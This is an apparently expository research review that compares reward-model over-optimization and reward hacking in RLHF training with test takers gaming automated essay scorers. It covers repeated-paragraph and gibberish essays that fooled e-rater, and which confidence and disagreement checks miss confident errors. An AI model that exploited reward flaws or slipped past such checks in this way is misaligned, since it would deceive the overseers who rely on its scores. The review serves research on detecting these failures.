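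High reward variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training either. In the example with a likely mediocre response, the starting variance is 0.82 with correct scores and 0.19 when the reward model underrates that response. But training stalls with the correct scores, because the variance collapses as the policy concentrates on the mediocre response. An evaluator who measured variance only before training would prefer the correct scores, even though they lead to slower training.

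## Training experiments with reward errors at different quality levels

Training experiments support the theory's prediction that hard optimization exposes a reward model's errors among the responses it scores highest, but they provide much less evidence about middling responses. None of the experiments below placed errors in a quality band chosen by people and then measured the effect, and most used another model instead of people to judge the results.

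### Over-optimization with a model as the reference

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of new human judgments. This reference model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies with best-of-n sampling or policy gradient training. The proxy reward kept rising, but the reference model's reward rose at first and later fell.

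If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in reference reward closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

policy gradient training: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets the rate at which reward errors reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results up to the best of 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to the best of 60,000.

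The later fall in reference reward suggests that the errors were not just independent noise. If the proxy reward equaled the reference reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation 0.6 times that of the reference reward, each one-point gain in proxy reward would bring a 0.74-point gain in reference reward, however much the policy was optimized. The reference reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers much longer than any in that data.

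Noise that is occasionally very large could also cause a fall by giving the highest scores to middling or poor responses. The curves show only the average reference reward, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing two policies of different sizes gives a rough check on whether starting quality matters. The larger policy began with better responses and gained less from training. But both policies peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and reference reward.

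Because the reference was a model, the labels in this experiment were also perfectly consistent, whereas people contradict each other and themselves on close calls. That inconsistency could be worst in the middle of the quality range. Gao and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that reward models may resemble each other. If the proxy and the reference both overvalue length, longer responses will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement that people might not see.

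In 2022, Anthropic researchers ran a related test with reward models trained on human choices. They split their crowdworkers' comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. Then they trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but at higher scores the second reward model scored the responses lower than the first did. The gap appeared later with larger reward models.

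This test detects errors that only one of the two reward models makes, so it misses any bias that both learned from the same crowdworkers, as the researchers warned. A gap at high scores also doesn't show how people would rate those responses.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined how much the amount of training data matters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The attainable gain in reference reward was roughly proportional to

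√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it still fit well when the researchers added noise to the labels. Once the amount of data is the limit, increasing it from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 25%.

The theory behind the formula assumes that nobody knows response quality when choosing which pairs to label. A developer who deliberately collected comparisons of excellent responses might do better, or might do worse if the reward model's damaging errors were among other responses.

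### Rubrics refined on excellent responses

Zhang and colleagues tested that strategy with rubric-based rewards. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight language model. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and weighted each criterion from 1 to 3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the policy's responses against the list, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. After training, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

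To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two responses and asked it to add or rewrite criteria to distinguish between them. Pairs of good responses came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and pairs of excellent ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each round of the longer versions, the researchers used the current rubric to score a pool of candidate responses, and GPT-4.1 then compared the top two. The most varied pool came from 16 leading models.

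One medical prompt describes a girl with symptoms of a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified the condition and recommended antibiotics, and each scored 18 out of 20 under the initial rubric. The refined rubric added a criterion for recommending an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response met. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

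The first four columns of figures below give the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B on different sets of prompts. The last two give the share of pairs on which the rubric chose the same response as GPT-4.1. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, either Qwen3-8B (the stronger one) or Qwen3-8B-Base (the weaker one).

| Rubric | General | LMArena | Health | Finance | Accuracy, stronger model | Accuracy, weaker model |
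| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four excellent pairs, varied sources | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

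The full refinement raised the win rate on every set of prompts, by 5 to 13 percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of these gains are much larger than chance would explain. Using varied sources added only 0.4 to 3 points, so its effect is less certain.

Refining the rubrics also delayed over-optimization. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the most refined rubrics did not decline until late in training.

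Comparing one good pair with one excellent pair is the best test of where accuracy matters, because both rubrics were refined the same amount. The excellent pair made the rubric 3.6 points more accurate on the stronger model's responses than the good pair did, and 1.2 points less accurate on the weaker model's. It also gave higher win rates on all four sets of prompts, as the theory predicts. However, the advantage was only 0.3 points on the LMArena prompts, and the accuracy differences are small enough to be partly chance.

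The 40.3% accuracy on the stronger model's responses is harder to interpret because the researchers counted ties as errors. A rubric that tied 42% of the pairs and ranked 70% of the rest correctly, which is better than guessing, would get about the same figure. The stronger model's responses may also have been closer in quality, so GPT-4.1 might have chosen between them less consistently.

Breaking ties could also account for much of the improvement. With four excellent pairs, accuracy on the stronger model's pairs rose by 8.9 points. If at least 18% of those pairs were tied at first, breaking that many ties at random would have raised accuracy just as much. But random choices would not have improved the trained policies, so the new criteria probably captured something that GPT-4.1 valued.

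These results don't separate middling responses from excellent ones on a human scale. The "high-reward" pairs came from an 8-billion-parameter model, and people might consider many of its responses middling. The experiment therefore supports improving a reward model's judgments of responses above the policy's current level, which could include middling ones if the policy is weak.

Excellent examples were less useful for an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pairs of responses labeled by GPT-4.1, then used it to train a policy on the health prompts. The trained policy won 26.8% of comparisons when the pairs came from the starting policy, but 22.4% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward model may have learned distinctions between Gemini's responses that mattered little for the policy's own responses. Supervised training on Gemini's responses, without any reward,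 gave a win rate of 25.8%, almost as high as training with the rubrics refined on one excellent pair.

Combining both kinds of pairs raised the reward model's result to 30.7%. But the policy's score on HealthBench, a test with criteria curated by experts, hardly changed (0.3036 to 0.3032). The researchers suspect that the added pairs taught superficial features that a model judge scores highly. By contrast, the most refined rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 0.3004 to 0.3513 and the score on a similar finance test from 0.2693 to 0.3018.

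The expert criteria matter because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreements between two sources of preferences wouldn't affect the comparison of refinement methods. But a rubric could then raise the win rate by capturing preferences that GPT-4.1 has and people don't. The gains on the expert tests make it unlikely that such preferences explain the whole increase in win rate.

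### Credit for half-correct responses

A rubric usually gives partial credit, and short-answer graders disagree with people most about how much credit a partly correct answer deserves. Shang and colleagues tested whether partial credit can slow training even when a program checks every criterion correctly. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both.

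When Qwen3-1.7B initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it stuck on the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both reward schemes tended to work well.

The push on each response, its probability times its advantage, helps explain the difference. Suppose a policy meets the easy constraint 60% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time, independently, so 57% of responses meet only the easy one and 3% meet both. If meeting one constraint earns 0.5 and meeting both earns 1, the average reward is 0.325. The easy-only responses then get a push of 0.57 × (0.5 − 0.325) = 0.10, compared with 0.03 × (1 − 0.325) = 0.02 for the fully correct ones. If only fully correct responses earn credit, the push is −0.017 for the easy-only responses and 0.029 for the fully correct ones,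 so training moves away from the easy-only responses.

Wrongly denying credit to half-correct responses could then help training, but only if the policy already succeeds occasionally. If it never meets both constraints, a reward for full success alone gives it nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues found exceptions in which the policy quickly learned both constraints with partial credit, while the stricter reward failed. They also cite work in which giving partial credit first and then rewarding only full success worked better than using the stricter reward from the start.

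The rubric experiments are another reason not to avoid partial credit in general, because their policies improved considerably while earning credit for each criterion. A long answer to a medical question can improve one useful detail at a time, whereas a response that satisfies an easy formatting rule may be no closer to satisfying a harder one.

### Which test pairs predict training results

Developers usually choose reward models by their ranking accuracy, so another way to find the costly errors is to see which test pairs best predict training results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels in each. Each reward model in turn served as the reference for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the possible gain in reference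 reward the policy achieved:

(gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gain from optimizing the reference directly).

The reward models' accuracy on pairs from RewardBench had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common policy gradient method. Reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

Wen and colleagues then generated many responses to each prompt, ranked them by reference reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n sampling, the reward model's accuracy on these pairs best predicted results when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the most predictive pairs had a preferred response from near the top and a rejected one from the middle. They suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so it depends more on the reward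 model's judgments of high-scoring responses.

This is some of the most direct evidence that judgments involving middling responses matter, but it has another possible explanation. A test pair helps compare reward models only if some of them get it right and others get it wrong. Pairs with a very large quality gap may be too easy for this, and pairs with a tiny gap too noisy. Accuracy on pairs that include a middling response could therefore predict training results well even if training doesn't depend most on those pairs.

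The experiment also varied the position of the test pairs, not of the reward models' errors. The researchers flipped labels at random, so no reward model had errors deliberately concentrated in the middle or at the top. "Middle" here means the middle of a model's ranking of responses to one prompt, and people might rate those responses as mostly good or mostly poor.

With five responses to each prompt instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and training results rose slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Taking the test responses from the model that would later be trained gave no consistent advantage.

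Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy more informative by ignoring errors that their theory considers harmless. Their measure counts a pair as correct if

score of the worse response < the larger of (score of the better response, policy's average score on that prompt).

If the policy's average score is 0 and the reward model scores the better response −1 and the worse one −0.5, the misranking counts as an error under ordinary ranking accuracy but not under the new measure.

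The experiments tested the new measure by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the reference reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in reference reward better than ordinary accuracy did, which supports the idea that errors below the policy's average matter less. The pattern was similar with a different reference model and with a GPT model as the judge.

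However, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help, although in theory it should. The measure also doesn't detect when a reward model overrates the policy's own responses. Such overrating raises the average score, so more of the reward model's errors on the test pairs count as harmless.

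Malik and colleagues found a much stronger link for best-of-n sampling. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The average test results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Most of the tests check for correct answers, so they don't measure how much people like the responses.

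For PPO, the same benchmark was useful mainly for identifying poor reward models. In experiments with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some reward models with high benchmark scores did badly because they and the policy started from differently fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Measuring accuracy alone, even separately in each quality band, would not reveal these mismatches.

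Studies from 2026 also found that the link between accuracy and training results depends on the test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two other personalized tests had correlations of 0.14 or less. All these values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the rankings included only six reward models. *PRMB* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results in counseling conversations, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It judged the selected responses by how closely their wording resembled counselors' replies, which is an indirect measure of quality.

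*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their choices in writing. The share of correct choices predicted training results only weakly, but on one dataset, a score that also considered the soundness of the explanation correlated with training results at 0.947. A reward model can choose the right response for a bad reason, such as length, and the same reason may lead it to the wrong choice once training has changed the policy's responses. Sorting test pairs by quality would not reveal this flaw if the model chose correctly at every quality level.

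### People as judges of the trained policies

For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies directly. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used each of nine reward models to build a set of preference pairs, with the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the preferred one and a response of random rank as the rejected one. They trained a separate copy of the language model on each set using DPO, a method that learns directly from such pairs. Finally, they collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models.

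The best copy had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy.

Ranking accuracy on people's earlier votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but the researchers had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and this narrow range of scores makes the correlation unreliable. The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. It may be too high, because it is the best result from the many measures the researchers compared.

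The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues replaced each reward model's average accuracy across categories, such as mathematics or coding, with a value near the low end of its category accuracies. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. A weakness in one quality band might have a similar effect, but they grouped prompts by subject and difficulty, not responses by quality. DPO also uses a fixed set of responses, so the policy has less opportunity to find new errors than under PPO.

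The Anthropic researchers who compared two reward models also tested whether better responses in the training data improve the reward model. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from an early language model. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among responses from the early model, responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and responses from policies already trained with a reward model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

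A later reward model, trained on all the available data, matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the early model, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the trained policies. Agreement fell steadily as the responses improved, but smaller differences between the paired responses could explain some or all of the decline.

The improvement from the mixed data is stronger evidence than most of the other results because people judged the final policies. But the mixed data contained both better and more varied responses, and the two policies trained on partly different prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of learning to judge excellent responses from the benefit of seeing a wider range of quality, including mid-quality responses.

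## Gaming by test takers, and the checks placed around machine scores

Test takers who write for the machine deliberately raise the proxy score whether or not the response gets better, as an optimizer does when it trains a policy. Exam organizations have studied this since long before reward models were used to train language models, and it is partly why they added checks around their machine scorers. In the most extreme errors they found, very bad essays received top scores, so these errors involve the ends of the scale more than the middle. Middling responses benefit most from a different check, human review of the cases a scorer is least likely to get right.

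### Essays written to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to trick e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring engine. The 27 writers included linguistics professors, students and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE prompts, they tried to write one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, scored the 63 essays from 1 to 6, with 0 for off-topic essays.

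| | Two readers | e-rater and a reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score | 52% | 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

The tricks had little effect on the human readers. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a companion study of ordinary GRE essays, in which the correlation between readers was 0.83 to 0.85 and e-rater was within a point of the readers 93% of the time. A narrow range of scores can't explain e-rater's low correlation on the trick essays, because the readers' scores for those essays had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

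Writers found it much easier to inflate a score than to deflate one. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, 20 of them by at least a point above the readers' average. Of the 24 meant to score too low, only 10 did, six of them by a point or more. The writers may not have caused all of the inflation. The companion study found that e-rater gave fewer very high and very low scores than people did, so it would have overrated many bad essays anyway.

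The size of each gap limits how highly human readers could have rated the inflated essay. Three essays scored at least three points too high, so the readers' average for them was 3 or less. Five more scored two to three points too high, so their average was 4 or less. The 12 essays that scored 1 to 1.5 points too high could have come from almost anywhere on the scale.

In the best-known case, reported by Zhang, e-rater gave its highest score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while people gave it the lowest score possible. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement by an American association of English teachers, describes other essays that got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from people. Some used key phrases from the question but agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyze. E-rater also underrated some essays, including ones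 with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

In these cases, the error appears in the lowest band when essays are sorted by human score and in the highest band when they are sorted by machine score. Neither sorting shows a dip in the middle. This is partly because a scorer can overrate an essay that deserves a 1 by five points, but one that deserves a 4 by only two.

### Nonsense, memorized text and shuffled words

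*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three undergraduates wrote in 2014 to test whether an essay had to mean anything to score well on automated scoring engines. The program takes one to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking gibberish full of long, rare words. One essay begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Perelman submitted 38 such essays to an ETS practice website that used e-rater. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Length mattered here too, as 14 of those 16 essays had 950 to 999 words.

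ETS researchers later built a flag to detect the program's essays. By Perelman's account of their 2018 study, a newer version of e-rater still gave the flagged essays moderate to high scores. They got 3s and 4s on two tasks like those in the GRE, and almost all got a 5 on a task that appears to come from the TOEFL. The flag therefore matters more than the improvement in scoring, since a nonsense essay that it missed on the GRE-like tasks would score in the middle band, among real essays of average quality.

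Perelman objects that the flag addresses the wrong problem, because no student could run the program during an exam. But students can learn to pad their essays and memorize rare words. ETS researchers had tested a mild version of this by replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer, less common ones, and found only a modest gain in scores. Perelman points out that this is just 10 words in a 200-word essay, so the test is weak evidence of how much a student could gain by using such words throughout.

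Memorized passages are a more realistic threat. On one GRE task, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. The ETS researchers who found this gap, quoted by Perelman, suggest that one reason may be coaching schools where students memorize large chunks of text. Human raters may give the resulting essays fairly low scores for being somewhat off topic, while e-rater gives them high scores for correct grammar and clear structure. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, though. Perelman cites evidence that ETS's classroom version of e-rater misses more than half of errors with articles such as "a" and "the", which could also raise the scores of writers whose first language has no articles.

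Short-answer scorers have a similar weakness. Ding and colleagues (2020) generated meaningless or irrelevant answers to standard test questions, and a leading scorer accepted up to 60% of those made by shuffling the words of real answers. Training the scorer on such answers helped considerably but didn't solve the problem. These errors give undeserved credit at the very bottom of the scale, where scorers normally agree well with people. A scorer that agrees with people on students' ordinary wrong answers may therefore still accept wrong answers designed to earn credit.

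### How far a policy resembles a test taker

The writers in Powers and colleagues' study made 54 attempts with a stated aim, while Frick and colleagues used each of their reward models to score 128,000 responses, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. If one ordinary response in 10,000 has some feature that earns a large undeserved score, 54 random responses have about a 0.5% chance of including one, while 128,000 would include about 13 on average.

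A policy also receives a score for every response during training, while a person sitting an exam gets no score until it is over. Gaming does not require intent. If the optimizer makes high-scoring responses more probable, whatever raised their scores will become more common, even if nothing in the policy represents the reward model or its flaws. The closest equivalent among test takers is probably a coaching school, which can observe many students' results and teach what seems to raise scores. Its students may think they are just learning to write well.

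The parallel does not hold for pure nonsense. Most training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which almost never writes gibberish. With a penalty strength (β) of 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With that advantage, gibberish that the starting policy would produce once in 10³⁰ responses would still be negligibly rare, but a stock opening that appears in one response in a thousand would spread to about 96% of responses if all the others scored equally. What a policy learns is therefore more like memorized phrases than the nonsense generator's output.

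Exams also differ from reward model training in how often anyone tries to game the scorer. Most test takers don't know how the scorer works, and many are presumably just trying to answer the question. In the Texas tests of spring 2024, the engine had a rule to catch essays that consisted mainly of the same text copied over and over, the trick that worked so well in 2001. It caught 0.0% of essays, after rounding. A serious flaw in an exam scorer can have little effect on its results because few people exploit it, whereas training against a reward model searches for high-scoring responses on every prompt and so can find such flaws.

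### Flags and additional readers

ETS responded to the 2001 results with filters that look for repeated words or for essays with little vocabulary in common with the prompt. In a later summary, also called *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) say that essays with this kind of repetition now go directly to human raters and receive no e-rater score. Such filters keep essays that belong in the lowest band from getting high scores, but they don't help when the engine misjudges an ordinary essay.

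A second score from a human guards against more kinds of error. Zhang described two arrangements ETS used in 2013. The TOEFL essay score combined human and machine ratings, while the GRE essay score used only human ratings, with the machine score as a check. On both tests, ETS brought in additional raters if the human and machine scores differed by more than a set amount.

If ETS had called in another reader for the trick essays whenever e-rater was at least two points away from the readers' average, it would have caught 8 of the 26 essays whose scores were successfully inflated. A one-point threshold would have caught 20, but it would also send more honest essays to another reader, because smaller gaps are common on them. On the ordinary GRE essays, only 7% of e-rater's scores were more than a point away from the readers' scores.

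A two-point rule helps least with middling essays. On a six-point scale, a machine can miss a 3 by at most three points, but it can miss a 1 or a 6 by five. Scorers that pull scores toward the mean also make their largest errors at the ends of the scale, where the rule is most likely to catch them. A scorer that confuses 3s with 4s would rarely trigger the rule, because those scores are only one point apart.

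Human adjudication rules have the same gap. In Texas, two people score each essay that goes to human readers, giving 0 to 3 points for ideas, and the student receives the sum. An expert steps in only if the two scores differ by more than a point, so an odd total almost always reflects an unresolved one-point disagreement. Averaged over the eight essay questions, 31% of the essays in a random sample had odd totals (9.5% had a 1, 11.6% a 3 and 9.9% a 5). Adding the two scores is a sensible way to settle a close call, but a total of 3 still means that one person thought the response was weak and the other thought it was fairly good.

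### Which responses Texas sends to people

Texas has the best published figures on mixed human and machine scoring. A scoring engine scores every response, and people then score some of them without seeing the engine's score. If a person scores a response, the human score is final. The table, based on figures from the Texas Education Agency, shows what share of responses people scored in spring 2024 and why.

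| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual response or score | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All reasons | 27.8% | 29.2% |

Some responses get a zero without human review, such as essays with eight words or fewer and essays that mostly copy the reading passage. Rules like these determined the scores of about 10% of essays. The engine also flags responses with many words it hadn't seen in training, and these go to an expert. Experts gave nearly all of them a zero, so the agency is considering whether they need human review. Both kinds of check mostly affect responses at the bottom of the scale.

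For the low-confidence category, a separate statistical model uses patterns in the engine's output to estimate how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score. The tenth of responses least likely to match go to people. The total exceeds a tenth because Texas retrained the engine during the testing period, and both versions selected responses. The next table compares human scores for these responses with those in the random sample, averaged over eight questions of each type.

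| Human score | Random sample | Low-confidence responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers: 0 of 2 | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| Short answers: 1 of 2 | 36.9% | 48.9% |
| Short answers: 2 of 2 | 37.0% | 33.1% |
| Essay ideas: 0–1 of 6 | 38.1% | 27.5% |
| Essay ideas: 2–4 of 6 | 43.4% | 63.0% |
| Essay ideas: 5–6 of 6 | 18.4% | 9.5% |

The check therefore selects a disproportionate number of middling responses, among both short answers and essays. This doesn't prove that the engine is less accurate on them, because a low-confidence score may still be right. A middle score also has a neighbor on each side, so an engine can more easily have low confidence there even if it measures quality equally well across the whole range.

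The selected responses were harder for the engine to score. On the two-point short answers, its exact agreement with the final human score was 78.5% in the random sample and 60.4% among the low-confidence responses, while human-human agreement fell only from 75.8% to 69.4%. On essays, the drops were closer in size. Exact agreement on the separate rubric scores fell by 12 percentage points between two people, and by 14 and 19 points for the engine's two component models. Human review therefore fixes a weakness of the engine on short answers, but on essays it often replaces one uncertain score with another.

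Human review of low-confidence answers still misses most of the differences between engine and human scores. Excluding the random sample and the flagged responses, about a fifth of two-point answers went to people because of low confidence. If the engine's scores differ from human ones on 39.6% of that fifth and on 21.5% of all answers, reviewing that fifth finds roughly 37% of the differences. The scores would still differ on about 17% of unreviewed answers. Many of these would be ordinary differences of opinion, since two people disagreed on 24% of the random sample.

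Texas has kept this arrangement. According to the Texas Tribune, people review at least a quarter of exam scores. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports state officials' estimate that using only human scorers would cost an additional $15 million to $20 million a year. About a third of the scores that Dallas challenged went up. The district chose which tests to submit, and a second person would also have changed some scores given by a first, so this share doesn't measure the engine's error rate.

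Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has also automatically rescored essays when a student's raw score is within one point of the next performance level. This directs human effort to cases where a small error can change a result, whatever the quality of the essay. But the rule favors students just below a boundary, since it does not apply to those who landed just above one because of an overly generous score.

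### Counterparts for reward models

Fresh human labels on a random sample of the current policy's responses serve the same purpose as the Texas random sample. Texas used part of its sample to retrain its engine on that spring's answers, much as Anthropic's researchers added comparisons of newer policies' responses to their training data in 2022. Random sampling guards against scoring errors mainly in the quality range where most of the policy's responses fall. If most responses are middling, people mostly check middling ones, and that range moves up as the policy improves.

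Labeling responses at random is an inefficient way to find the rare ones that a reward model overrates. Suppose 10 of a policy's 10,000 responses are bad but score in the top 1%. A person who checks 100 responses at random has only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of them, while a person who checks the 100 highest-scoring responses will find all ten. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used high-scoring responses to refine its rubrics, which delayed over-optimization, although GPT-4.1 rather than people compared the responses. Neither random checks nor checks of the top scores expose a bias that people share with the reward model, such as a bias toward padding or polish.

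Human review of uncertain cases can also be used with reward models trained on pairs, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability for every comparison. A developer could send people every pair for which the predicted preference is between 40% and 60%, which means a score gap of less than about 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one reward point, this rule selects 31% of the pairs that contain an average response, but only 5% of those that contain a response two standard deviations above the mean. As in Texas, most of the review goes to responses in the middle of the range. People also disagree with each other most on these pairs, so a developer would need several labels for each pair to learn much.

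Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a cheaper version in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They sent uncertain comparisons to a strong model judge and let the reward model decide the rest. This was more accurate on reward-model benchmarks than sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, and it improved the results of policy training. These results are good evidence that a reward model's uncertainty can identify its weak judgments. The study did not test whether people would be equally useful as the second opinion.

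No check based on uncertainty will catch a confident mistake. A developer who reviewed only pairs of answers with similar scores would have missed the misleading answer about US elections that Anthropic's largest reward model strongly preferred in 2022. Comparing several reward models can expose such errors if the models make different ones. Texas makes a similar comparison between the two models in its scoring engine. An essay goes to an expert if the models' scores differ by more than a point, or if it is very short but scores above the minimum. Experts gave no credit for ideas to between 8% and 48% of the essays selected by these two rules, depending on the question.

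Disagreement between reward models is a weaker safeguard when the models have similar flaws. If each of three models overrates 2% of responses, all three will overrate the same response 8 times in a million if their errors are independent, and 20,000 times in a million if they share every error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that training against a group of reward models worked better than training against one, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs. Using a group did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the models in it shared some errors.

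General language models from different companies also share errors. In the 2026 coursework study by Corsi and colleagues, models from three companies usually erred in the same direction, overrating the weakest assignments and underrating the strongest. If all three make the same mistake at the ends of the scale, comparing their scores gives little warning of it. In the middle, where the average error was much smaller, disagreement between the models is probably a better sign that a person should check the score.
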